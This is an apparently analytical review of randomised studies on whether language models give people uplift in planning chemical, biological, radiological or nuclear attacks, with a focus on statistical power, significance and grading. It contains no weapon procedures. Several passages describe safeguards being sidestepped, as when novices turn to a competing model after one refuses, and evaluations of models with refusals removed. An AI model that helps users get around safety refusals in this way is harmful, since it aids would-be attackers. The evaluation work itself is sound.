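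Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Suppose researchers want 80% power to detect a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%. They plan a two-sided test, which looks for a change in either direction, at the 5% level. The usual approximation for the number of people in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

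where p₁ is the success rate without the model and p₂ the rate with it. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The calculation then runs as follows:

- (1.96 + 0.84)² = 7.84
- 0.066 × 0.934 + 0.132 × 0.868 = 0.1762
- (0.132 − 0.066)² = 0.004356
- 7.84 × 0.1762 ÷ 0.004356 ≈ 317

The study would need about 317 people per group, roughly four times as many as the trial had. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, small effects are very expensive to detect. A 1.4-fold gain takes about 18 times as many people when the starting rate is 6.6% as when it is 50%:

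| Success rate without model | Success rate with model | Risk ratio | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.6% | 9.24% | 1.4 | about 1,640 |
| 6.6% | 13.2% | 2 | about 317 |
| 6.6% | 19.8% | 3 | about 99 |
| 50% | 70% | 1.4 | about 90 |

The trial was much smaller than this because its planners expected far more people to succeed. Hong and colleagues based the plan on simulated success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. A one-sided test with 90% power, meaning a 90% chance of detecting that difference, required about 75 people per group. Specialists and experienced forecasters surveyed for a companion study expected 12% and 27%, which would require about 115 per group by the same formula. Both sets of expectations were too high. The control group's actual success rate was 6.6%, and the researchers later calculated that the trial had 36% power to detect an odds ratio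 of 2, which is a rise from 6.6% to about 12%.

The formula is only approximate when successes are rare. For that reason, Hong and colleagues replaced the corresponding test with an exact one, which usually needs somewhat more participants.

Stricter significance thresholds and comparisons between kinds of participant require even more people. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a p-value below 0.005 for new causal claims about AI, because early mistakes could set bad precedents. At that threshold, detecting the doubling takes about 539 people per group instead of 317. The stricter threshold reduces false positives, but researchers who adopt it without recruiting more people will miss more real effects. According to the guidelines, testing whether an effect differs between kinds of participant takes around four times as many people as testing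 the main effect.

### Small gains over several steps

Completing a long project requires succeeding at every step, so modest help at each step could produce a large overall gain. Suppose three steps have success rates of 50%, 40% and 30%. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all three is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3, or 6%. A model that multiplies each rate by 1.4 raises them to 70%, 56% and 42%, and the overall chance to about 16.5%. That is an increase by a factor of 1.4³, or about 2.74.

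Independence here means that a person who succeeds at one step is no more likely than anyone else to succeed at the next. But careful and persistent people tend to do well at every step. In the extreme case, everyone who passes the hardest step also passes the other two. Then 30% of people complete the sequence without the model and 42% with it, so the overall ratio is only 1.4.

In the trial, the same people tended to succeed at several tasks. If success on each of the three core tasks were independent, the control group's rates (55%, 18% and 12%) would mean about one person completing all three, but five did. The treatment group's rates (69%, 16% and 18%) would mean one or two, but four did. The rules caused some of this, since participants had to grow cells successfully before they could try to produce a virus.

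Active Site's plain-language summary of the trial describes the chance of completing the sequence as the product of the chances for each task. That is correct only if each chance refers to people who have already passed the earlier tasks. The sample-size plan did assume that the same people would tend to succeed at both growing cells and producing a virus. This assumption raised the control group's chance of completing the sequence from 13%, the product of its simulated rates for each task, to 18.8%.

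Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that allows for differences in skill between participants. The model's estimate of the risk ratio for the whole sequence is 1.32, far below the 2.74 from the simple calculation. This estimate also reflects the results for molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA), at which the treatment group succeeded slightly less often. It is very uncertain (95% credible interval 0.69 to 2.35), but it does not suggest that the gains multiplied across the three tasks.

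### Partial progress and pooled results

To measure partial progress, Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into ordered steps, such as requesting materials and then requesting the correct ones. They used ordinal regression to estimate the odds that someone with a model would get further than someone without one. The probability that models helped people progress was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

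The treatment group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps, but these are not 21 separate findings. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four, so a single early advantage can show up at every later step. Progress also doesn't guarantee completion. The treatment group was behind only at the last step of molecular cloning, which decided whether a participant succeeded at the task. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends measuring different abilities separately, including finding information, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovering from failure. This would show more clearly which obstacles a model removes.

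Pooling combines the results of several tasks. Hong and colleagues did this with a Bayesian analysis, which starts with a range of plausible effects and uses the data to narrow it. They estimated a separate effect for each of the five tasks but assumed that the effects were related, so tasks with many successes, such as growing cells, could inform the estimates for tasks with few. For a typical task of this kind, the estimated risk ratio was 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If the assumptions hold, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio lies in that range, and an 85.5% probability that models help at all.

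The researchers added this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than a planned one. Other versions of the analysis gave similar pooled estimates, which is somewhat reassuring. However, how well the result applies to a "typical" task depends on how well the five tasks represent laboratory work. Hong and colleagues call the benefit modest, which is a fair description of 1.42, but the interval also includes effects greater than a doubling.

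### Many tests, many chances of a false alarm

If a model has no effect, a single test at the 5% level will give a false alarm 5% of the time, but 20 independent tests will give at least one false alarm about 64% of the time. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of 20 tests would need a p-value below 0.0025 to count as significant.

Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing four individual tasks in addition to the main outcome, arguing that each task reflects a distinct skill and that a correction would be too strict. For growing cells, the p-value was 0.059 among all participants and 0.025 among the 128 who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. Only the second is below 0.05, and neither would pass a Bonferroni correction for four tests, which requires a p-value below 0.0125. Another problem with the second figure is that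 the people who stay to the end of a trial may differ between the groups.

Correcting for multiple comparisons makes false alarms rarer but misses more real effects. When a study tests whether a model is dangerous, missing a real effect may be the worse mistake. Choosing one main outcome in advance reduces the need for correction, but it helps little if almost nobody achieves that outcome.

### "No significant effect" and "shown to be small"

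A non-significant result means that the study could not distinguish the effect from zero. The effect may be small, or the study may have been too small to detect it. To show that an effect is small, researchers must decide in advance how large an effect would matter, then check that the whole confidence interval lies below that limit. This is the idea behind equivalence testing, which *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* suggests considering when researchers expect little or no effect.

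The trial's main result would pass the check if the limit were a quadrupling but fail if it were a doubling, because its interval reaches 2.62. Hong and colleagues conclude that mid-2025 models "did not substantially increase" completion of complex laboratory procedures, but they also describe the trial as underpowered. Many people would call a doubling substantial, and the main outcome alone can't exclude one.

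Showing that an effect is small also takes a large study. Suppose models make no difference to a success rate of 6.6%, and researchers want an 80% chance that their 95% confidence interval will exclude a rise of 6.6 percentage points. By the same kind of approximation, they need about 222 people per group, or about 890 per group to exclude a rise of 3.3 points.

An imprecise estimate can still settle whether there is an effect. Zhang and colleagues report a ratio of 4.16, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The size of the gain is uncertain, but even the low end of the interval is more than a doubling.

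### Should these studies test for significance at all?

Some researchers think uplift studies should not aim for statistical significance. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot with ten novices at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Three of the five novices with ChatGPT completed a laboratory procedure on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. The success rate was three times as high with ChatGPT, but if ChatGPT made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would occur by chance about 26% of the time.

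Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that formal hypothesis testing makes no sense for uplift studies, because people vary too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation and the outcomes are too hard to measure. They prefer to describe in detail how people use the system, including what mistakes they make and where. They recommend dividing the procedure into segments that everyone attempts, even after failing an earlier one, so that researchers can see where help matters. They would give observations of behaviour as much weight as scores. In their view, regulators and designers do not yet use uplift studies for "go/no-go" decisions that depend on a single answer.

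In their early sessions, a version of ChatGPT that could process video and audio often told people to press a red button on equipment that had no such button. Observation showed why those people got stuck, which a pass rate would not have revealed. The researchers concluded that the interaction between people, AI and equipment is a likely point of failure for novices, and therefore a possible place for safeguards.

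The argument against testing is less convincing, because variation between people is a reason to assign them at random and recruit more of them. Observation alone can't show what people would have managed without the model. Romero-Severson and colleagues do favour larger studies, and they offer a rule of thumb. If a determined attacker has a 1% chance of giving up after a failure, the treatment group should have about 100 people, so that the study can detect uplift that occurs about 1% of the time. But 100 people would give only a 63% chance of seeing at least one such case, and it is unclear why an attacker's chance of giving up should match the frequency of uplift.

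Some developers need a numerical threshold for uplift. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* presents a rule that researchers at Amazon and outside specialists used to decide whether a model gave novices "material uplift" in planning attacks. The difference in mean scores had to be significant at the 5% level after a Bonferroni correction and equal to at least 10% of the scale. Both conditions had to hold for people who wrote a plan with the model from the start and for people who used it to revise an existing plan. Only the radiological results met the rule, and the developer added safeguards and tested the model again before releasing it more widely.

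Observations could have helped the developer design those safeguards, but they could not have shown whether the scores had crossed a limit set in advance. Each condition added to the rule makes a real effect easier to miss. A model may fall short of the threshold because it provides little uplift or because the study had too few participants. A developer should therefore check the confidence interval before treating the result as reassuring.

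## Do models help people write better attack plans?

Volunteers can write a complete plan for an attack without making or buying anything. In a plan-writing study, they read a scenario that gives a hypothetical attacker a goal and limited resources, and write down how they would proceed. Only some of them have access to a model. Specialists then grade the plans, ideally without knowing who had access.

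These studies need no laboratory. They can also cover chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, for which practical tasks that are both safe and realistic are hard to devise. But a grade is only an expert's opinion of a written plan, which may read well and still be unworkable.

### Teams of three with seven weeks

RAND's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) was an early randomised study. It tested two unnamed chatbots as they stood in the summer of 2023, so its findings are dated. Researchers worked in teams of three, usually with a strategist, someone with experience in biology and someone who knew language models. For each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet, one also had "LLM A" and one also had "LLM B". These 12 main teams, and three others with a different mix of skills, had seven weeks and up to 80 hours per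 member to write a plan for a biological attack.

Eight specialists graded the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). Four judged the biology and four judged the operation. They scored each plan on their own, then met for two days. At the meeting, the lowest and highest scorers explained their reasons, and everyone scored again. The researchers combined the two grades into a "viability" score by multiplying them and taking the square root. A plan that is weak on one side scores lower this way than it would with an ordinary average. For example, one team scored 4.50 for its operation and 1.25 for its biology, which gave it a viability score of 2.37, compared with an ordinary average of 2.88.

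Plans from the main teams with a chatbot averaged 3.30, and those from the internet-only teams averaged 3.52. The difference of 0.22 points was not significant (p = 0.64). Teams with LLM A did slightly better than the internet-only teams and teams with LLM B did somewhat worse, but neither difference was significant. No plan reached 7, the lowest satisfactory score on the scale.

Mouton and colleagues concluded that the chatbots of the time could not help people plan a biological attack, but their data only count against a large gain for the teams they studied. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, calculated from the published team scores, runs from about 1.2 points worse with a chatbot to 0.8 points better, so a modest gain remains possible.

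The chatbots' safeguards also affected the result. LLM A refused many detailed questions, and the teams using it went back to search engines. LLM B answered more freely, but it gave useful information in small pieces, which took time to collect and check. The study therefore measured what people could get from chatbots with safeguards, which may be less than the underlying models could provide without them.

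Who was on a team seemed to matter more than whether it had a chatbot. The three additional teams all had a chatbot and worked on the same scenario. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models, and their plans came last and third from last among the 15. The third was highly skilled with language models but had no background in biology or operations, and its plan scored 5.24, the highest of all.

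The team's chat logs and interviews suggested that its good biology score came mainly from careful reading of the scientific literature rather than from the chatbot. The team also had an easier assessment because it finished late. Only four specialists graded its plan, and they did not hold the two-day meeting that had lowered the other teams' scores by more than half a point on average.

The teams' impressions were a poor guide to the quality of their plans. One team with LLM B reported that it had got the information it needed, but its plan scored 1.98, the lowest of the 12 main teams. The software developers in METR's study misjudged their AI tools in much the same way.

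### OpenAI's small gains and the argument over them

In the same month, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reported a study of people working alone. Of the 100 participants, 50 had a PhD in biology and professional laboratory experience, and 50 were students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group, chosen at random, had GPT-4 and the internet, while the other half had only the internet.

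Participants completed five separate written tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, from the first idea to release. Each task concerned a different process and agent, so that nobody would come away with a complete set of instructions. Sessions lasted up to five hours, and the median participant needed about three.

An outside specialist graded the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4, and a second specialist confirmed the grades. The main scale, from 1 to 10, measured accuracy, meaning whether an answer included all the key steps. Anyone who missed an early step got no credit for the more advanced steps that depended on it. This rule is sensible because a real project would fail at the missed step.

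On average, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on accuracy than experts without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher than students without it. On completeness, which is whether the answers included the necessary detail, the differences were 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. OpenAI called this "at most a mild uplift" and reported that none of the differences was statistically significant. People with GPT-4 were no faster than people without it, and they found the tasks about as hard.

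Some of the gain in completeness may come from how people write, a possibility OpenAI itself raised. A model produces long, detailed answers, whereas someone searching the web may find a detail but not write it down. The study also can't show whether experts benefit more from a model than students do, because only the experts had a research version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions. Any difference could come from their training or from the unrestricted model.

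The public argument was about statistical significance. OpenAI had corrected for multiple comparisons, and Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, argued that the correction was unnecessary and had hidden a real effect. In his view, the study had one obvious question, whether GPT-4 made people more accurate, and a single test of overall accuracy would have shown a significant effect.

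Others read the statistics the same way. *OpenAI says there's only a small chance ChatGPT will help create bioweapons*, a blog post, quotes a press report that pointed to a footnote in which OpenAI called the overall advantage in accuracy "statistically significant". Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, also noted that the results would have been significant without the correction.

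Marcus is right about overall accuracy if the company chose that measure before seeing the data. His supporting arguments are weaker. He observed that the experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, and compared this to five coin flips all landing tails, which has a 1 in 32 chance. That figure applies only if the five results are independent, but the same people did all five tasks. If the group with GPT-4 happened to include slightly better biologists, it would tend to do better on every task.

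He also pointed out that on one task, 4 of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached a score of 8, the company's threshold for concern, compared with 1 of the 25 without it. Only five people reached that score in total, and if GPT-4 made no difference, a split at least this favourable to it would occur about 17% of the time.

Even a clearly statistically significant result would not have shown whether 0.88 points matters. OpenAI admitted that it did not know how large an increase would be meaningful. Marcus replied that in this field a tiny effect could be disastrous, because only one malicious expert has to succeed. He may be right about the stakes, but his argument would apply to almost any gain, so a developer can't use it to decide which gains should delay a release.

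### Larger ratios from Anthropic

Anthropic's trials found larger effects with later models. In 2024 the company tested Claude 3 with 30 experts and found no significant uplift. In March 2025 it reported that novices with a model did somewhat better than those without one, but that even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

Later in 2025, for the release of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic had people write plans for acquiring a biological weapon. On average, those with Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group, and those with Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. These effects are much bigger than any in the RAND or OpenAI studies, but each group had only eight to ten people.

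As a rough calculation, if each group had nine people and individual scores had a standard deviation of half the group's average, the 95% confidence interval would be about 1.6 to 4.0 for Opus 4 and about 1.1 to 2.7 for Sonnet 4. Under those assumptions, Opus 4 almost certainly helped, but the trial could not reliably show that it helped more than Sonnet 4.

Another drawback of score ratios is that their maximum depends on the control group's score. In a 2026 trial of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic tested 33 biologists with PhD-level training on written tasks in virology and on catastrophic scenarios. Those with a model scored 0.64 out of 1 and those with only the internet scored 0.37, a statistically significant difference. The ratio is 1.73, well below the 2.53 for the older Opus 4. But when the control group scores 0.37, even perfect answers would give a ratio of only 2.7. A lower ratio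 can reflect a stronger control group or an easier task, so it doesn't show that the newer model is less helpful. Similarly, PhD-level biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high as their control group on a virology task, but that ratio can't be compared directly with the others.

Anthropic's results show that models can now help trained biologists write better plans, which the studies of early 2024 could not establish, but the results leave open whether those plans would work. According to *CB Threat Models*, a set of third-party notes on Anthropic's risk categories, no participant in the catastrophic-scenario trial of Mythos Preview wrote a plan that graders considered both highly uplifted by the model and credibly executable.

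### Writing a plan and revising one

The largest of these studies, published in July 2026, is the one for which Amazon's researchers and outside specialists devised their rule for "material uplift". It covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios. The researchers invited more than 7,000 people, over 2,000 registered, and 527 took part, although the group sizes listed for the four domains add up to 531.

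The researchers wanted participants who could plausibly act on a model's advice but could not already plan such an attack. For three of the domains, they therefore excluded people with no relevant scientific education or too much. They set no minimum for the nuclear scenario because ordinary coursework would be of little use. These criteria fit a policy based on whether a model creates new attackers, but they leave out trained scientists, who had gained the most in OpenAI's study.

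Each scenario had a fixed goal and budget. In three of them, a lone attacker had $7,500 and aimed to harm at least 100 people. The nuclear scenario gave a smuggler $75,000 and was about obtaining and moving material, so it did not test whether anyone could design a weapon.

Within each domain, the researchers divided participants into three groups of roughly 45. One group wrote plans using only the internet, and another used the internet and the model. The third group spent six hours writing plans using only the internet, then returned on a second day to revise them with the model for four more hours.

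This design measures two kinds of uplift, which the researchers call "generative" and "revisionist". Generative uplift is how much the model helps someone write a new plan, and they measured it by comparing the first two groups. Revisionist uplift is how much the model helps someone improve an existing plan, and they measured it by comparing each person's plan before and after revision. The distinction is useful because a beginner starting from scratch needs to be told what the steps are, while someone who already has a draft can ask the model what is wrong with it.

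The comparison for revision has a serious weakness because only the third group came back for a second day, so nobody revised a plan with the internet alone. Most people can improve a document if they return to it for four more hours, and the study can't separate the effect of that extra time from the effect of the model. Another group revising without the model would have solved the problem, but it would have required recruiting perhaps 45 more people in each domain.

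The grading was more careful. At least two technical and two operational specialists graded each plan, and the researchers added another grader when the scores were far apart. The graders did not know who had used the model. To keep this hidden, participants wrote in the first person and staff removed remarks that revealed the model's use. The researchers also told graders not to mark plans down for using short bullet points if the necessary steps were there. This reduces the advantage a model gets from writing at length, which had been a concern in OpenAI's study.

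### Significant, and at least a tenth of the scale

Amazon's rule required a statistically significant difference of at least 10% of the scale, which is one point on a scale from 0 to 10, or ten percentage points for an estimated probability of success. One measure of plan quality was enough, but it had to show this difference both for plans written from scratch and for revised plans.

Requiring a minimum effect size prevents a trivial difference in a large study from causing alarm, but the 10% threshold is a judgement. The experts in OpenAI's study gained 0.88 points on a scale from 1 to 10, or 9.8% of its range, so their gain would have fallen just short of Amazon's threshold regardless of its statistical significance.

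Requiring both kinds of uplift is harder to defend. The researchers justify it by noting that it makes false alarms less likely, but an attacker needs only one way to benefit from a model. If a model made competent planners of beginners starting from scratch but did nothing for people who already had a draft, the result would not count as material uplift under this rule. In at least one domain, the two comparisons did show significant changes in opposite directions.

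The researchers report that only the radiological domain met the rule. The biological and nuclear domains showed no material uplift. In the chemical domain, the model helped people revise the operational side of their plans but did not improve the science.

The radiological finding is less secure than this summary suggests. Under the rule restated in the caption of the paper's main chart, a measure qualifies only if both comparisons are significant and large enough. Yet the written results include significant radiological uplift only in the technical measures for plans written from scratch, with no matching gain described for revised plans. The researchers' first recommendation is also to find out why the model provided generative uplift. Going by the text, the result meets half of the rule. It is still good evidence that the model helped beginners write radiological plans, and a cautious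 developer would act on it, as this one did by adding protections before wider release. But anyone who cites the study as a case of a model crossing a preset threshold should first check that the revised plans passed too.

Amazon had reported a very similar result six months earlier. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon’s Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of one of the company's models, which a contractor, Nemesys Insights, ran with nearly 800 participants. The study also found that the model was below the overall threshold but improved the scientific and technical parts of radiological plans. The July paper doesn't name its model, and the two papers may describe the same study with different participant counts, so they may not be independent confirmations of each other.

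The study found no material uplift in biology, but the model may have helped with biological plans by less than the study could reliably detect. With about 45 people in each group, a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 0.6 standard deviations or more, and correcting for multiple comparisons raises that threshold.

### Estimates of success for plans nobody carries out

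In the Amazon study, graders scored the quality of each plan and also estimated the probability that it would succeed. The researchers compared the average estimates with how often real plots had succeeded in the past. They also had specialists judge whether the model's instruction was at an expert's level.

| Domain | Material uplift reported | Instruction rated expert-level or better | Estimated chance of delivery with the model | Threshold from past cases |
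|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 69% | 11% | 55% |
| Biological | No | 19% | 7% | 26% |
| Radiological | Yes | 68% | 23% | 7% |
| Nuclear | No | 26% | 8% | 17% |

In the chemical domain, specialists rated most of the model's instruction as expert-level, but the participants' plans showed no material uplift. Good advice alone evidently does not produce a better plan. A developer who graded only the model's answers would have rated the chemical and radiological risks about equally.

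Oddly, the less often real attackers have succeeded in a domain, the more easily a plan exceeds its threshold. The threshold for radiological plots is 7%, because only 3 of 42 known plots led to the use of a weapon, while the threshold for chemical plots is 55%. The estimates in the table also cover only plans written or revised with the model, so they describe how good those plans looked and don't measure what the model added.

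The estimates themselves may be unreliable. Graders gave the radiological plans a 21% chance of causing mass casualties, which in this scenario meant at least 100 people. None of the 42 real plots had harmed that many, and beginners with at most ten hours seem unlikely to do so much better than real plotters. The specialists also disagreed. For the biological plans, technical experts put the chance of mass casualties at 2.6% on average, while operational experts put it at 19.6%. The researchers used the lower figure in each case, which is reasonable but doesn't show which group was right.

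Differences between groups are more trustworthy than these absolute figures. If a grader is too optimistic about every plan, the error affects both groups and largely cancels out when the researchers subtract one average from the other. It does not cancel out if the model causes the error, for example by making a bad plan sound professional. Blinding doesn't prevent this, because a grader who doesn't know who had the model can still be impressed by fluent prose.

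Even a real improvement in a plan may not make an attack more likely. On RAND's scale, a plan that rises from 3 to 4 goes from having significant flaws to multiple flaws, and neither version would work. A rise from 7 to 8 could matter far more, although both raise the average by the same amount. The number of plans that specialists consider workable is therefore at least as informative as the mean score, and researchers should report both.

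A written plan also doesn't show how much its writer understands. Someone can copy a correct step from a model without being able to perform it or notice when it goes wrong. Mouton and colleagues stress that they studied only planning, and they expected execution to be harder. They cite a database of 209,706 terrorist attacks over about 50 years. Of these, 36 involved a biological weapon, and the median death toll in those 36 was zero.

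Researchers could use harmless projects to test how well a plan's grade predicts its success. Specialists would grade beginners' plans for an ordinary laboratory task, then the beginners would try to carry them out. If high-scoring plans succeeded much more often than low-scoring ones, a one-point gain on a dangerous plan would be easier to interpret. The test would fit Vaccaro and colleagues' proposal to check proxy tasks against other safe tasks, and it would cost far less than another study of 500 people.

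## Do models help novices answer expert questions in biology?

Scores for attack plans depend on a grader's opinion, whereas researchers can score questions with known answers by counting correct responses. Zhang and colleagues, a team from the AI data company Scale AI, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and two universities, used such questions in a study published in February 2026. Novices with models did far better than novices with only the internet, and those with models outscored experts on some sets of questions. Models working alone often scored higher than novices using them.

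### The people and the questions

The ten people who alternated between conditions came mostly from fields such as English, film and psychology. They answered the written questions over two months for $28 an hour. The 47 programmers did the coding tasks for $50 an hour, usually one task each. Some people in both groups had experience testing or prompting language models, so they may have used the models better than most novices would.

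The treatment group could use several leading models from mid-2025 and compare their answers. About a third of all messages went to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could also ask Google's Deep Research tool for a long report once an hour, and they did so on 37.5% of tasks.

The best known of the eight task sets is the Virology Capabilities Test. SecureBio, which created the test, says it has 322 questions about practical laboratory virology, many of them about why an experiment failed. Some include images. The questions cover methods that could be used for both research and misuse, but exclude overtly hazardous material. The novices attempted 60 of the questions, with up to 90 minutes for each.

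Five other sets also had written questions, and two involved coding or long design problems. People had 13 hours for the longest problem, in a set called Long-Form Virology, with two hours for reading and eleven for its six parts. On every task, people recorded their best guess and their confidence every 30 minutes.

### A fourfold rise in the odds

The study's headline figure of 4.16 times the accuracy (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87) is an odds ratio, not a ratio of accuracies. Zhang and colleagues estimate that accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, about 3.4 times as high. Starting from 5%, the interval corresponds to 12% to 27% accuracy with models.

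The gain varied a good deal between task sets. These are the main scores that the researchers give in their text:

| Task set | Internet only | With models | Experts | Models alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% | – |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% | 41.1% (average) |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | – | 25.3% | 32.5% | 49.2% (best) |
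| LAB-Bench (practical research skills) | – | 42.2% | – | 60.5% (best) |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard general questions) | – | 27.8% | – | 10.7% (average), 21.1% (best) |
| ABC-Bench, one of three coding tasks | 16.7% | 77.8% | – | – |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | – | – |

The low scores on the first three sets are partly due to the scoring. Each question lists between four and ten statements, and an answer counts only if it picks out exactly the true ones. Random guessing would succeed about 6% of the time with four statements and 0.1% with ten. When the researchers instead counted how many changes each answer needed to become correct, people with models were still closer at every checkpoint, so the all-or-nothing rule did not create the gap between the groups.

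Long-Form Virology was the only question set on which models did not improve performance. The researchers think this may be because everyone received the key scientific paper, but there are other possible explanations. Only about 15 people attempted the problem, and the instructions accidentally left out a section, so the researchers dropped three of the ten grading criteria for one part. Models may also help less with long, connected work. Giving the paper to only half of each group would have distinguished between these explanations.

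### Did novices really beat the experts?

Experts' scores were available for four sets, and novices with models scored higher on three of them. But on the sets in the table with expert scores, the novices had up to 90 minutes per question, while the experts had 15 to 30. The control group's scores hardly improved with time, so extra time alone doesn't bring novices to expert level, but it might have helped the experts. A fairer comparison would use the novices' guesses after 30 minutes.

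The samples are also too small to show whether novices with models or experts did better. Two people attempted each question from the Virology Capabilities Test. If one of them had models, the 27.7% score for novices with models comes from about 60 answers and has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, roughly the same as their lead over the experts. Their ten-point lead on the Human Pathogen test and seven-point deficit in molecular biology are similarly uncertain. Their lead over the control group on the virology test is clearer, at more than three standard errors.

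The expert scores are also an uncertain standard. Each expert answered only some of the questions, and xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) warns that baselines of this kind probably underestimate experts with experience of the particular problem. The study provides good evidence that models raised novices' scores into the experts' range on these questions, but weaker evidence that models raised them above it.

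*How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that experts scored 22% on the Virology Capabilities Test, novices using models scored 28%, and the latest models alone scored 55% to 61%. The first two scores match the study's. The scores for models alone are from newer models than the novices had, and may come from different questions.

The top of that range matches the 61% that xAI reported in November 2025 for Grok 4.1, tested with safeguards removed and only on questions without images. On the full test, SecureBio measured 52% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the highest score it had recorded by then. A few months later, SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* listed a score of about 54% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The jump from 28% to around 60% therefore partly reflects about a year of progress in the models, and it overstates how many points the novices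 lost by using them badly.

### Little sign of trouble with safeguards

The study's summary says that 89.6% of participants with models "reported little difficulty" in getting information with dangerous uses despite safeguards, and Scale AI's own account says that nearly 90% indicated no meaningful barriers. The 89.6% are the participants whose notes contained no complaints about refusals or filters, according to a language model that searched them. The researchers had asked for general reflections after each task, including any moments when a model had been unhelpful, but had not asked whether safeguards got in the way.

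People may run into a refusal and not mention it. Potts and Sudhof (2026) studied 100,000 chatbot conversations in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* and found that users gave no overt sign of a problem in 79% of the cases where something went wrong. The percentages in the novice study also fit a total of 77 rather than 57, so the researchers probably counted some people more than once.

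Many of the questions were about ordinary biology, which a model has little reason to refuse. When one model did refuse, the novices could ask another. SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4, which the novices could use in the second half of the study, refused over 90% of the questions on the Human Pathogen test. Novices with models still scored 41.3% on that test. This suggests that one developer's safeguards achieve little when a competitor's model will answer the same question.

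Zhang and colleagues go further and conclude that current safeguards barely mitigate dangerous use. The notes can't support that, because help with a test question isn't necessarily help with a weapon. A direct test would give models prompts that they ought to refuse. When SecureBio did this with GPT-5.6 Sol and its safeguards, the model refused 66% of high-risk prompts and answered 99% of safe ones.

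### Why models often did better alone

On molecular biology questions, the best model scored 49.2% alone, while novices who could use several models scored 25.3%. The novices would have scored higher by copying that model's answers, but they didn't know which model was best, so the average model is a fairer comparison. On the Human Pathogen test, novices with models scored almost exactly the same as the average model.

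Novices may choose badly among the answers they receive. About half of those with access to models expressed doubt about which model to believe. One participant said that two models contradicted each other on a virology question, and had to search elsewhere to decide between them. Suppose three models are right 60%, 45% and 30% of the time, and their errors are independent. Someone who picks among their answers at random would be right 45% of the time, while someone who always recognises a correct answer would be right about 85% of the time.

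*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025), a study of whether people can learn when to rely on models, points out that someone who rightly distrusts an answer still gets the question wrong if they can't solve it themselves. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has studied Soviet-era and other weapons programmes, similarly told Hindustan Times that a user who needs a model's help won't know when its advice is bad. If this is the main reason for the gap, novices will remain unreliable until models make fewer mistakes, and people with enough training to spot them may gain more.

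Novices may also word their questions poorly. The researchers gave the models each question in a standard form that asked for every true statement. One participant noticed that a model had looked for the single best answer instead of all the correct ones, and such an answer would be marked wrong under the all-or-nothing rule. *The Collaboration Gap in Human-AI Work* (2026) describes a more general problem, in which people spend time rewording requests and restoring assumptions the model has lost. Practice and better software could fix much of this, so a study of today's novices would understate what the same models could do for them later.

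Novices may also receive the right answer and override it. Zhang and colleagues partly favour this explanation because people who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. But people weren't randomly assigned to defer, and they may have deferred more on questions that were easy for the models. If overriding is the main problem, performance could rise without any new skill, because people come to trust models more. That trust would also lead them to follow a model's mistakes on a practical project.

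The platform logged people's conversations with the models, and these logs could help decide between the explanations. If a model gave the correct answer and the person submitted something else, the person chose the wrong answer or overrode the model. If no model gave the correct answer in the conversation but one did when given the question in its standard form, the person probably asked poorly. The published analysis relies mainly on people's notes, which are less useful for telling these cases apart.

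Humanity's Last Exam seems to be an exception, because novices with models beat the best model alone by seven points. The researchers suggest that people add more on less structured questions. However, this set had only 18 questions, so the likely standard error is about 11 points, which is larger than the lead. The researchers also cut this set short after participants found its questions online. The result is therefore weak evidence that novices improve on what models can do.

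The whole gap matters for risk because anyone can copy a model's answer to a written question, so the model's own score indicates how well novices might soon do on such questions. That score may become the more important figure as models do more of the work without people.

### What the test questions leave out

The study's main statistical weakness is its small number of participants. The same ten people answered about 200 written questions, so the results depend heavily on those ten. Adding questions would measure their performance more precisely but wouldn't show how other novices would do. The ABC-Bench coding tasks had about 15 people each, enough to detect a rise from 16.7% to 77.8% but not a modest gain.

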